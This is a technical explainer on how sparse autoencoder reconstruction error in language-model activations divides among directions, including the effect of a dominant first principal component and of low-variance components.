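# How Sparse Autoencoder Reconstruction Error Falls on Probe, Unembedding and Principal Directions

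## How reconstruction error divides among directions

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Most current language models are transformers, and the activation that interpretability researchers study most in them is the residual stream, a vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. This vector has between a few hundred and several thousand entries (2,304 in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google). After the last layer, the model converts it into a score for every token that could come next.

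Reading an activation's entries one at a time seldom reveals what it encodes, because most entries respond to a mixture of unrelated things. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a model represents many more concepts than it has dimensions, each as a direction in activation space, and that the concepts interfere only a little because few are active on any given input. If this is right, it should be possible to write an activation as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that learns such a list.

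### The sparse autoencoder and its error

An SAE has two halves. The encoder maps an activation x to a long code z, and the decoder maps the code back to a vector x̂, the reconstruction:

z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of the code z is a latent, and each latent has a decoder direction, which is a column of W_dec. The SAE scales this column by the latent's value and adds it to the reconstruction. The code is much longer than x, but nearly all of its entries are zero on any one token. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on the residual stream of OpenAI's GPT-4.

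The older training method minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the sizes of the latents and so pushes most of them to zero. Gao and colleagues replaced the penalty with TopK, which keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. Another variant, JumpReLU, gives each latent a learned threshold below which it is set to zero. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, uses JumpReLU. All these versions share the squared error term, which weights error equally in every direction and depends on neither the labels a human might care about nor the model's next-token prediction.

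Sparsity makes the reconstruction imperfect. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark suite for SAEs, includes a baseline that rotates the activations onto their principal components. The rotation reconstructs x perfectly, but its code has about as many active entries as x has dimensions. An SAE restricted to a few dozen active latents has to leave out part of x, and that part is the error vector, e = x − x̂.

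The standard summary of e is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

Here E is the average over tokens and x̄ is the mean activation. Explained variance is one minus the FVU. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than always returning the mean. The FVU can go above 1 when the errors are larger than the spread of the data, as *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) notes.

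Not all published figures use this formula. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports an explained variance computed without subtracting the mean, which makes it a share of the activations' squared length. If the mean is large, an SAE can score well on this measure just by storing the mean in the bias b. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the variance of the error instead of its mean square, so an SAE that missed by the same vector on every token would get a perfect score. *SharedSAE* (2026) trains on a ratio computed for each token and then averaged, but evaluates with the pooled, centred formula above. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) lists two explained variances among SAEBench's outputs, one of them labelled as an earlier, incorrect formula. This section uses the pooled, centred version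 because it divides exactly among directions.

### Three families of directions

A direction is a vector v of length 1. The dot product v·x is the activation's coordinate along v, and v·e is the error in that coordinate. Probe, unembedding and principal directions all matter for judging an SAE.

Principal components are computed from the activations alone. They are the eigenvectors of the activations' covariance matrix Σ. These directions are mutually perpendicular and can be ordered by how much the activations vary along them, starting with PC1, where they vary most.

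A probe direction is the weight vector of a linear probe, a classifier (usually logistic regression) trained on labelled examples to predict a concept from a model's activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes on 113 yes-or-no datasets. For each dataset, they recorded the model's activation at the last token of each prompt and fitted a classifier to predict the label, such as whether a headline had made the front page. The direction depends on the fitting method as well as the concept.

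Unembedding directions are part of the model's weights. The output layer has one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the model computes a token's score by normalising the final residual stream and taking its dot product with that token's vector.

### The total as a weighted average

Let C = E[eeᵀ] be the matrix of average products of the error's entries. The mean squared error along v is then vᵀCv, and the variance of the activations along v is vᵀΣv. Their ratio is the directional FVU:

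FVU(v) = vᵀCv / vᵀΣv

This ratio is interpreted like the total, but for a single coordinate. A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction along v, and 1 means no better than predicting the mean. The ratio is defined only when the variance along v is nonzero. Because C is not centred, a constant error along v counts, as it should.

To connect this to the total, take any orthonormal basis v₁, …, v_d, that is, d perpendicular directions of length 1 in a d-dimensional space. By Pythagoras, the squared length of e is the sum of its squared coordinates in that basis, so the total squared error is the sum of the terms vᵢᵀCvᵢ. The total variance V is likewise the sum of the terms vᵢᵀΣvᵢ. Write wᵢ = vᵢᵀΣvᵢ / V for the variance share of direction i. Dividing the total error by V, and multiplying and dividing each term by the variance along its own direction, gives

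FVU = w₁ FVU(v₁) + w₂ FVU(v₂) + … + w_d FVU(v_d)

Because the shares add up to 1, the total FVU is an average of the directional FVUs, weighted by variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) uses a two-term form of this identity that separates PC1 from everything else.

The principal components form an orthonormal basis, so the squared errors along them sum to the total squared error. Squared errors along probe or unembedding directions do not, because these directions overlap. Suppose an error vector has length 1 and points exactly along one probe direction, and a second probe direction has a cosine of 0.9 with the first. The squared errors along the two are 1 and 0.81, which sum to 1.81, but the total is only 1. Unembedding directions have to overlap, since GPT-2 small, for example, has 50,257 vocabulary tokens and at most 768 directions can be mutually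 perpendicular in its 768 dimensions. The squared errors along a few probe directions can also sum to less than the total, since most of the error may be perpendicular to all of them. A statement such as "probe directions account for a tenth of the error" is therefore meaningful only if it refers to the subspace those directions span, because the squared errors inside and outside that subspace sum to the total.

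The weighted average also limits how bad any one direction can be. Every term in it is zero or positive, and any v can serve as the first member of an orthonormal basis, so w FVU(v) cannot exceed the total. Hence

FVU(v) ≤ FVU / w

where w is the variance share of v. Take an SAE with a total FVU of 5%. Along a direction that holds 70% of the variance, the directional FVU is at most about 7%. Along a direction that holds 1%, the bound is 500%, which allows the SAE to do much worse than always guessing the mean. The bound drops below 100% only when the direction's share is larger than the total FVU. Most directions are nowhere near that. In a 2,304-dimensional space the shares in any orthonormal basis average 1/2,304, or 0.043%, and for a direction with that share to get any guarantee at all the SAE would have to explain more than 99.95% of the variance.

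This is a worst case, which an SAE reaches only if all of its error lies along v. The linear case gives some reason to expect that low-variance directions are reconstructed badly in practice, though the worst case alone doesn't show this. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) analyzes an autoencoder that can only project activations onto k dimensions. Its squared error is lowest when it projects onto the k largest principal components. It then has a directional FVU of 0 along each component it keeps and 1 along each of the others. If the discarded components together held 2% of the variance, the total FVU would be 2%, and the reconstruction would lose any concept that the model represented only in those components. An SAE is more flexible, since it can choose different latents for different tokens, and the paper presents the linear model only as a tractable stand-in.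 But SAE training creates the same kind of pressure. A latent lowers the loss by the squared error it removes, averaged over all tokens, so a latent for a concept that moves x only slightly, or only on rare tokens, reduces the loss only a little.

### Shrinkage, shift and noise

A directional FVU of, say, 45% can come about in quite different ways, and they do not do the same damage. Let a be the coordinate v·x, with mean μ and variance σ², and let â be the same coordinate of the reconstruction. Fitting a straight line that predicts â from a gives

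â − μ = s(a − μ) + b + n

where s is the slope, b is a constant (a single number here, not the SAE's bias vector) and n is whatever the line misses, with mean zero and no correlation with a. The directional FVU then splits into three parts:

FVU(v) = (1 − s)² + b²/σ² + Var(n)/σ²

A slope below 1 is shrinkage, which makes differences along v smaller in the reconstruction. The constant b shifts every token's coordinate by the same amount. The remainder n acts as noise to anyone who reads only this coordinate.

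The L1 penalty is well known to cause shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give the simplest case, an SAE with one latent whose correct value is 1. With λ = 1 the training loss is (1 − f)² + f, where f is the latent's value. This is smallest at f = 1/2, so the SAE returns half the true value. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measured the effect by keeping each SAE's active latents and refitting only their magnitudes to minimise the error. For an L1-trained SAE, this closed 91% of what the paper calls the reconstruction gap and raised the magnitudes by nearly a quarter on average. For a TopK SAE, the average magnitude did not change. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried a weaker correction in a one-layer language model, where they froze the SAE and learned one rescaling and one shift per latent. This removed the shrinkage but recovered only a small part of the advantage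 of their own improved design, and they concluded that the penalty also leads to worse directions.

A slope below 1 can also arise without any penalty, because the SAE is imperfect. Rajamanoharan and colleagues define a bias measure γ such that dividing every reconstruction by γ minimises the squared error; γ below 1 indicates shrinkage. They note that even when γ = 1, the mean squared length of the reconstructions is smaller than that of the inputs by exactly the mean squared error. Similarly, along a single direction, if neither shifting nor rescaling â could reduce the error, the slope equals 1 minus the directional FVU. A short reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the training penalty introduced bias. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found Gemma Scope reconstructions to be about 10% shorter than the activations. An unbiased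 SAE that missed 19% of the squared length would produce roughly the same shortening, since 0.9² = 0.81.

An SAE is deterministic, at least in the forms described here, so the same x always gives the same x̂. What looks like noise along v depends on the rest of x: which other concepts are present and which latents are active. Part of that dependence is linear. Engels and colleagues fitted the best linear map from the activation to the error vector and found that it explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. They also checked whether the map was only undoing shrinkage, in which case its predictions would have pointed almost exactly along x, with a cosine near 1. The actual cosine was about 0.5. So part of the error along a given direction is a fixed linear mixture of other coordinates, and a reader with access to the whole reconstruction might be able to correct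 for it.

### Four tests of whether a direction survives

Directional FVU measures how far the reconstructed coordinate lies from the original, relative to the original's spread. Shrinkage, shift and noise all count as error. The measure requires no labels, but it doesn't show whether the lost part of the coordinate carried the concept.

A frozen probe, trained on original activations and applied unchanged to reconstructions, tests whether reconstruction preserves a concept. The probe's score depends only on the coordinate along its weight vector, the same coordinate used to compute the directional FVU, but its accuracy depends only on whether that coordinate falls on the right side of a threshold. If the threshold is at the mean, shrinkage alone doesn't change accuracy, while a shift can greatly reduce it by moving one class across the threshold. Kantamneni and colleagues instead score their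 probes by AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Neither a shift nor a positive rescaling changes the ranking, so a frozen probe's AUC would reflect only the noise.

A refit probe is a new probe trained on the reconstructions. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained such probes in a March 2025 research update from Google DeepMind to test whether SAEs preserve the information needed for a particular task. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) similarly used four text-classification datasets, averaging the reconstructed activations over all the tokens of a text before fitting a logistic regression. Refitting can change both the probe's threshold and its direction, so a refit probe that does well may be detecting the concept along a different direction in x̂ while the original direction is badly damaged.

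A linear probe refit on the reconstruction x̂ can even do better than one trained on the original activations x. Computing x̂ from x cannot add information about a label, by the data processing inequality, but it can make more of the existing information usable by a linear probe. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define the information available to a restricted class of predictors and show that processing can increase it. Their example is decryption: the encrypted text and the public key together determine the message, but nobody with limited computing power can predict anything from them until someone decrypts the text. An SAE can do something similar on a small scale because its encoder is nonlinear. Suppose a label is positive when some coordinate of x is far from zero on either side, with the two sides equally common.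 A linear probe on that coordinate can do no better than chance. Now suppose the SAE has one latent for large positive values and another for large negative values, and their decoder directions both lean a little toward the same third direction. The reconstruction then has a component along that third direction which grows with distance from zero, and a linear probe can read the label from this component even though it counts as reconstruction error. Whether trained SAEs do this often enough to matter is an empirical question, but because it is possible, an unchanged refit score does not prove that the reconstruction is a faithful copy.

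The last test ignores labels and looks at what the model does. One replaces x by x̂ while the model is running, lets the later layers carry on, and measures the change in the next-token predictions. The usual score is loss recovered:

1 − (loss with x̂ − normal loss) / (loss with a blank − normal loss)

Loss here is cross-entropy, which is low when the model gave high probability to the token that came next. The blank is the zero vector in Rajamanoharan and colleagues' definition and the mean activation in *SharedSAE*. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) also describes a version that uses the KL divergence between the full output distributions instead of the loss on the correct token. Gao and colleagues observe that setting the residual stream to zero damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores high by comparison. Their 16-million-latent SAE recovered 98.2%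 of the loss by this measure, but GPT-4 with the reconstructions in place predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

Replacing all of x tests every direction at once, but an experimenter can test a single direction by injecting only the error along it. Errors of equal size need not have equal effects, because the later layers pass on some directions strongly and others hardly at all. In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) estimated how a small change at a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B travels, on average, to the last layer, and found that relatively few directions carry most of the effect. They build on the observation that the later layers' sensitivity to a direction has no direct relation to the activation variance along it. When they deleted the 768 least-transmitted of the 2,304 dimensions, probes on the rest did better on SAEBench than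 probes on the full activations. They caution that the deleted dimensions may still hold meaning. A direction could in principle pass the other three tests and fail this one, or the reverse.

### A worked example

Suppose the activations have a total variance of 1,000, and half of them contain a certain concept. Along one direction, the coordinate averages +1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, and is normally distributed within each class with a standard deviation of 0.5. The variance along this direction is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25, or 0.125% of the total. A probe that thresholds the coordinate at zero classifies 97.7% of cases correctly, because the threshold is two standard deviations from each class mean.

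If the SAE multiplies this coordinate by 0.6 and adds independent noise of standard deviation 0.6, the class means move to ±0.6 and the standard deviation within each class becomes √(0.3² + 0.6²), or about 0.67. The threshold is then 0.89 standard deviations from each mean, and accuracy falls to about 81%. The mean squared error along the direction is 0.4² × 1.25 + 0.6² = 0.56, so the directional FVU is 0.56/1.25, or 45%. The same error is 0.056% of the total variance of 1,000, so an SAE whose FVU would have been 5% with this coordinate intact has an FVU of 5.056%.

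Other distortions of the same coordinate give different combinations of scores:

| What the SAE does to the coordinate | Directional FVU | Percentage points added to total FVU | Frozen-probe accuracy | Refit-probe accuracy (this coordinate only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies it exactly | 0% | 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Multiplies it by 0.6 | 16% | 0.020 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Adds noise, standard deviation 0.6 | 29% | 0.036 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
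| Multiplies by 0.6 and adds the noise | 45% | 0.056 | 81.4% | 81.4% |
| Subtracts 1 from every value | 80% | 0.100 | 75.0% | 97.7% |
| Replaces it by its mean | 100% | 0.125 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The constant shift has nearly twice the directional FVU of the shrunken, noisy copy, yet a new threshold would undo all the damage it does. The noise is the same size in the third and fourth rows, but it does more harm in the fourth because shrinkage has already brought the classes closer together. A check for overall shrinkage would also miss the fourth row, because γ computed on this coordinate alone is 1.08 even though the slope is only 0.6. In the last row, the concept has disappeared from the direction entirely, but explained variance falls by only an eighth of a percentage point.

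## Error hidden behind the largest principal component

In the worked example, the concept's direction held an eighth of a percent of the variance. In the middle layers of many language models, most of the rest lies along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). Delisle and Tan studied ten models: GPT-2, four sizes of Pythia (a family of research models from the nonprofit EleutherAI), Qwen-2.5-7B, two sizes of Llama-3.1 and two of Gemma-2. In each model's middle layer, PC1 held between 70% and 99.9% of the activation variance. The SAEs they trained reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, so their total scores were excellent even where they lost a third of the variance in all the other directions.

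### Why PC1 can hold nearly all the variance

A few tokens with enormous activations are responsible for the largest principal component. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports values of about 2,000 in a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, where the median size is about 0.2. They appeared in only two fixed entries of the vector, and only on the first token of a text and on the first full stop or line break. They hardly changed from one text to the next. Setting four of them to zero destroyed the model's ability to predict text, but fixing them at their average values did no harm. The model apparently uses them as constants, and they draw much of its attention to the tokens that carry them.

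*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains why the middle layers are affected. One or two early feed-forward blocks usually write the huge values, the residual stream carries them forward, and late blocks cancel them by adding the opposite values. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 56 blocks (two per layer), blocks 8 and 10 write the values and blocks 54 and 55 remove them. Delisle and Tan's layer-by-layer figures for the 12-layer Pythia-160M fit this account. PC1 holds 21% of the variance after the second layer, 93% after the fourth and 45% after the eleventh.

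Rare tokens can have this much influence because variance grows with the square of distance. If a fraction p of tokens lies a distance D from the rest, all in the same direction, they add p(1 − p)D² to the variance along that direction. Suppose p is 1.4%, about the share of large-norm tokens in Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 data, and D is 50 times the typical distance of ordinary tokens from their own mean. The added variance is then about 35 times the variance of the ordinary tokens, and one direction holds 97% of the total. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) proved that one sufficiently long vector also makes a single direction dominate when the mean is not subtracted from the activations. When they stopped the first feed-forward block of Llama-3-8B from writing to the first token, no single direction dominated.

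### Splitting the score in two

Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents on 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text, cut into passages of at most 128 tokens. Each SAE had four times as many latents as the activation has dimensions. They then split the FVU into a part for PC1 and a part for everything else:

FVU = w₁ FVU(PC1) + (1 − w₁) FVU(rest)

Here w₁ is the variance share of PC1, and FVU(rest) is the squared error outside PC1 divided by the variance outside PC1. Let q be the fraction of the total squared error that lies along PC1. The last term in the split is the error outside PC1, so it equals (1 − q) FVU, and therefore

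FVU(rest) / FVU = (1 − q) / (1 − w₁)

In these SAEs q was below 0.3%, so the ratio was almost exactly 1/(1 − w₁), which Delisle and Tan call the dominance factor. This is the largest value the ratio can take, since q cannot be negative.

GPT-2 gives a simple check. On 200,000 held-out tokens, PC1 held 96.85% of the variance, and the SAEs left 14.06% of the remaining variance unexplained. Multiplying 3.15% by 14.06% gives 0.44%, which matches the measured total FVU. By the usual score these SAEs explain about 99.6% of the variance. The same measurement for nine of the models gave:

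| Model | Variance share of PC1 | Total FVU | FVU outside PC1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 0.037% | 33.0% | 891 |
| GPT-2 | 96.85% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 31.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.74% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 30.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.21% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 26.4 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.50% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 22.2 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.10% | 1.03% | 14.9% | 14.5 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.92% | 2.04% | 11.3% | 5.5 |
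| Gemma-2-2B | 77.58% | 4.67% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.29% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

The Qwen SAEs have the best total score of the nine but the worst score outside PC1. They explain 99.96% of the variance, but a reconstruction that copied PC1 and used the mean for every other direction would explain 99.89%. Total FVU is therefore a poor basis for comparing SAEs across models, or even across layers of one model. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 accounts for only 11% of the variance, so total FVU could understate the error outside PC1 by a factor of at most 1.12.

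### Comparison with principal components

An error of 33% outside PC1 could mean that the SAE is poor or that the remaining variance is hard to compress. Delisle and Tan compared the SAEs with two simpler methods, each using 64 numbers per token for the space outside PC1. Using the next 64 principal components for every token left 34% to 74% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. Choosing the 64 components with the largest coordinates for each token reduced this to 21% to 64%. The SAEs left 12% to 32% on the same data, although their 64 latents also had to reconstruct PC1.

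So the SAEs find structure that principal components miss, but they are small by current standards, and their error depends on their capacity. In a separate GPT-2 experiment, the median FVU outside PC1 was 14.9% with the standard settings. It fell to 13.1% when the number of latents doubled and to 11.3% when 128 latents could be active instead of 64. The percentages in the table describe these SAEs, but the dominance factor depends on the activations, so it applies to any SAE that reconstructs PC1 well.

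### How latents rebuild PC1

The obvious way to reconstruct PC1 is with a latent whose decoder direction points along it (or two, if the coordinate takes both signs). But several partly aligned latents can do the job equally well. Let v₁ be the PC1 direction and u any direction perpendicular to it, and take two decoder directions that lean away from v₁ on opposite sides:

d₊ = cos θ v₁ + sin θ u

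d₋ = cos θ v₁ − sin θ u

If both latents have the value a/(2 cos θ), their components along u cancel and the sum is exactly a v₁. This works for any u and any angle θ below 90°, so infinitely many solutions reconstruct the input perfectly. TopK limits how many latents are active but not how large they are, so the training loss is the same for all of these solutions. An L1 penalty favors the solution in which both directions point along PC1, because the latents' absolute values add up to |a|/cos θ, which is smallest when θ is zero.

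Delisle and Tan found that their TopK SAEs mostly used partly aligned latents, which they call tiles. Each SAE had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of the latents in use. At most 2.6% of them had a close match in an SAE retrained from a different random start. Only five of the ten SAEs had any latent pointing mostly along PC1. By contrast, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a pair of latents with nearly opposite decoder directions reconstructed most of PC1. Each had a cosine to PC1 above 0.75 in absolute value.

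Tiling makes the reconstruction depend on cancellation between large components outside PC1. Removing one latent of the pair above leaves a component of (a/2) tan θ along u. For a squared cosine of 0.04 with PC1, this is about 2.4 times as large as the PC1 coordinate. To measure cancellation in the trained SAEs, Delisle and Tan took the latents most aligned with PC1, added up the squared lengths of their separate contributions outside PC1, and divided the total by the squared length of their combined contribution outside PC1. The ratio was 1.9 in Gemma-2-9B and 457 in Qwen, compared with slightly below 1 for random sets of latents. In Qwen, even a small mismatch between such large contributions can leave a substantial error outside PC1.

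The later layers are sensitive to errors outside PC1. The researchers took the 50 latents whose individual removal most damaged next-token prediction, and removed only the part of each latent's contribution outside PC1. In four models, including GPT-2 and Qwen, this reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage, even though it left the reconstruction of PC1 unchanged.

Tiling doesn't explain most of the error in GPT-2, though. Adding an L1 penalty to the TopK loss made the 50 most important latents far more reproducible, raising the share with a match in another training run from 6% to 95%. Yet the FVU outside PC1 barely changed, from 13.94% to 13.87%. In another experiment, training started with one latent already pointing along PC1. The median number of tiles fell from 65 to one, but the FVU outside PC1 rose from 14.9% to 16.5%.

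### Removing PC1 before training

Delisle and Tan propose a remedy they call bypass. They compute PC1 from the training activations, subtract each activation's component along it, and train the SAE on what is left, so the SAE doesn't need to use latents on PC1. To get a full reconstruction, they add the exact PC1 component back.

In Qwen, bypass lowered the FVU outside PC1 from 33.0% to 21.8%, a relative reduction of 33.9%. In the other eight models in the table, the reduction was between 0.8% and 4.9%. Part of the reduction comes from the extra number that bypass stores for each token. With 63 latents plus the PC1 coordinate, which matches the original budget of 64, Qwen kept 99.4% of its gain and three other models kept between 68% and 80%. Inserting the reconstructions into the model increases next-token loss, and bypass shrank that increase by 44% in Qwen and by 1% to 11% in the other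 models.

On ordinary tokens, Qwen has many more latents aligned with PC1 than the other two models. About 27 of its 64 active latents were at least slightly aligned with PC1, compared with 3 in GPT-2 and 1 in Pythia-1.4B. On tokens with very large norms, the number was about 63 in all three models, which leaves little room for anything else. Even so, two thirds of Qwen's improvement came from the 1.9% of tokens with very large norms. On the other 98%, the squared error outside PC1 fell by 15%, which is more relevant to anyone who wants to read concepts from ordinary words. Training on whitened activations reduced Qwen's error outside PC1 by about as much as bypass did, but increased its total error.

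For most of these models, then, bypass does much more to correct the score than to improve the SAE. GPT-2's SAEs still leave 13.7% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained after the change. PC1 also can't simply be discarded, because the model depends on it. Replacing the PC1 coordinate with its average raised Qwen's next-token loss from 2.58 to 8.44 and GPT-2's from 3.93 to 4.73. In GPT-2, using the average for each token position instead brought the loss back to 3.93, so nearly everything the model uses from PC1 is a fixed function of position.

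### Published SAEs and the choice of tokens

Many published SAEs avoid the problem because of their training data or because their activations were normalised. Delisle and Tan measured the ratio of FVU outside PC1 to total FVU in several collections. Apart from one special case, the ratio was highest in Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, where the median was about 2.1. One SAE for layer 13 of Gemma-3-1B had a total FVU of 12.4% but an FVU outside PC1 of 27.4%. At layer 22, the ratio was only about 1.35.

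The median ratios were between 1.02 and 1.05 for the original Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs. The training data for *Gemma Scope* (2024) leaves out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, and Delisle and Tan also left them out of their test. OpenAI's SAEs work on activations rescaled to a common length, which removes the huge norms. The ratio for the same OpenAI SAE was 1.03 on the rescaled activations and 10.9 in the original units.

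The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) is a special case because it excluded activations with extremely large norms from training. These occurred most often on the first token. Tested on all tokens, the Qwen-Scope SAEs had a median ratio of 98.8, but this mostly reflects failure on tokens they were never trained to reconstruct. One SAE for layer 7 had a total FVU of 102% and an FVU outside PC1 of nearly 18,000%. Excluding the 0.8% of tokens with the largest norms lowered these to 24.0% and 24.7%. On the full data, the dominance factor was about 345, which overstated the measured ratio of 175 because this SAE also reconstructed PC1 badly.

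The choice of tokens matters just as much for the models in the table. When Delisle and Tan recomputed PC1 without the first token of every passage, its variance share fell from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia-1.4B it fell only from 96% to 92%, and in Qwen it stayed at 99.7%, since massive activations also occur later in the text. In Gemma-2-2B the share was still 67%, but excluding all special tokens reduced it to 15%.

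Passage length has a similar effect, because short passages contain proportionally more first tokens. One published SAE for Pythia-160M had a total FVU of 2.4% on 128-token passages and 11.9% on 2,049-token passages. Its FVU outside PC1 changed much less, from 19.4% to 17.8%. The researchers' table uses passages of at most 128 tokens, so the ratios for GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B would probably be smaller on long documents.

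### The directions outside PC1

Delisle and Tan call the variance outside PC1 "content variance", and their probes give some support for the name. They trained linear probes on four text-classification tasks covering sentiment, news topics and emotions, using activations averaged over up to 64 tokens. With the full activation, mean accuracy was between 79% and 86%, depending on the model. Removing PC1 changed it by less than 0.2 percentage points. PC1 alone, although it has most of the variance, gave only 38% to 40%, compared with about 35% for random guessing.

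Separating PC1 from all the other directions doesn't show which of those directions carry meaning, or how the error divides among them. A lower FVU outside PC1 also doesn't necessarily make concepts easier to read. In Qwen, bypass removed a third of the error outside PC1, but probes given 20 of the SAE's latents improved by only 0.4 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval that included zero. These probes read the latents instead of the reconstruction, so they only indirectly test what the reconstruction preserves.

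FVU(rest) is still a variance-weighted average, so it can hide the loss of a concept, as total FVU can. In Qwen, losing a direction that holds a thousandth of the variance outside PC1 would raise FVU(rest) by only 0.1 percentage points.

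## Low-variance components and training on whitened activations

The SAE training loss counts squared error equally in every direction, so a latent for a low-variance direction does little to lower it. Perfectly reconstructing a coordinate with variance 0.1, instead of returning its mean, lowers the loss by only 0.1, while reducing the directional FVU of a coordinate with variance 100 by one percentage point lowers it by 1.

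In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with decoder directions frozen at random values. Their results give an idea of how much an SAE gains just by pointing its latents at high-variance directions. The SAEs explained 43% of the variance when the directions were drawn uniformly, and 57% when they were drawn from a Gaussian with the activations' own covariance, which made them lean toward the largest principal components. The accuracy of probes that read a single latent rose only from 0.669 to 0.692.

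### Reverse water-filling

Rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression, has an exact answer to a simpler version of the problem. Suppose the coordinates along the principal components are independent and Gaussian, and a code can spend only a fixed number of bits per activation, on average over long blocks. After R bits, the smallest possible squared error on a component with variance σ² is σ² · 2^(−2R), so each extra bit cuts the error to a quarter. The next bit therefore saves most on the component with the most error left. The best code keeps spending there until the errors are level at some value θ, and it spends nothing on components whose variance was below θ to begin with:

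FVU(vᵢ) = min(θ/σᵢ², 1)

This is called reverse water-filling. For four components with variances 100, 10, 1 and 0.1 and an error level θ of 0.5, the code uses about 3.8, 2.2, 0.5 and 0 bits, and the directional FVUs are 0.5%, 5%, 50% and 100%. The squared errors add up to 1.6 out of a total variance of 111.1, so the total FVU is 1.4%. The loss here is gradual, and a component can lose half its variance while still being allocated some bits, whereas the linear autoencoder in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* either keeps a component or drops it.

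### Where the model fails for SAEs

An SAE has a limited number of latents, and this affects which directions it can reconstruct easily. Variance depends on both how often a feature fires and how strongly. A feature that adds m to a coordinate on a fraction p of tokens, and zero on the rest, gives that coordinate a variance of p(1 − p)m². If it fires on one token in 10,000 with strength 100, the variance is about 1. A feature that is always present and takes the values +1 and −1 equally often also has a variance of 1.

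In a TopK SAE, a latent for the rare feature takes up one of the k places only when the feature fires, and it then removes a squared error of up to 10,000. Latents for the other feature take up a place on every token and remove a squared error of 1 each time. The SAE may therefore learn a rare but strong feature even though its direction has little variance.

The size of the dictionary imposes a separate limit. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) models training as dividing N latents among features to minimize the sum of pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), where pᵢ is how often feature i fires and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss remaining on that feature when it has nᵢ latents. For a feature that is a single direction, the first latent reduces the sum by about pᵢmᵢ², which is close to the feature's variance if the feature is rare. The limit on dictionary size therefore favors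 high-variance features, rather than the strong features favored by the limit on active latents. The model assumes that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. According to the paper, real SAEs violate both assumptions.

How well an SAE reconstructs a concept also depends on how many directions the concept is spread over. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) models reasoning text as a stable cue along one direction, such as the recurring word "wait", plus variation spread over many others. The sparsity penalty applies to each small coordinate separately, so an SAE can capture much of the difference between reasoning and other text through the cue alone and reconstruct the spread-out part badly.

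### A test with known features

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation as a sum of about 20 of them. The features' firing rates were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, matching the data.

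All four SAE types explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka each recovered 7% to 9%. BatchTopK applies the limit on active latents across a batch of tokens, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. Almost all the recovered features were the ones that fired most often.

At these firing rates, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of the expected squared strength, and the most frequent 43% account for nearly 99%. An SAE could therefore miss more than half of the features and lose very little explained variance.

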